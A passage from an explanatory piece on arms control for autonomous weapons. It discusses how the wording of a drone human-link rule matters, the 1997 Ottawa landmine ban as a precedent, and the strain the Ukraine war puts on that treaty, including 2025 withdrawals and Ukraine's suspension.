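The effect of the rule in the last row depends on its wording. A rule that required a live link until impact would ban terminal guidance, and neither army in Ukraine would accept that. A rule that only required the pilot to choose the target before the link failed would restrict armies much less and would still ban drones that search for their own targets.

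### The landmine precedent

Governments that cannot get a treaty through the CCW can write one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW tightened its limits on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate without a veto, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Even the United States hardly used such mines for decades.

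The landmine ban is an encouraging precedent because a mine is itself a simple autonomous weapon that targets people. But a government can count mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, which it cannot do with software. Many armies also thought they could manage without mines, whereas armies today expect autonomy to become more useful.

The war in Ukraine has tested the mine treaty severely. Russia, which never joined, has laid mines across large parts of the country. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the Russian threat, and their withdrawals took effect within months. Ukraine could not leave so easily, because the treaty binds a member at war until the war ends. Instead, it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.
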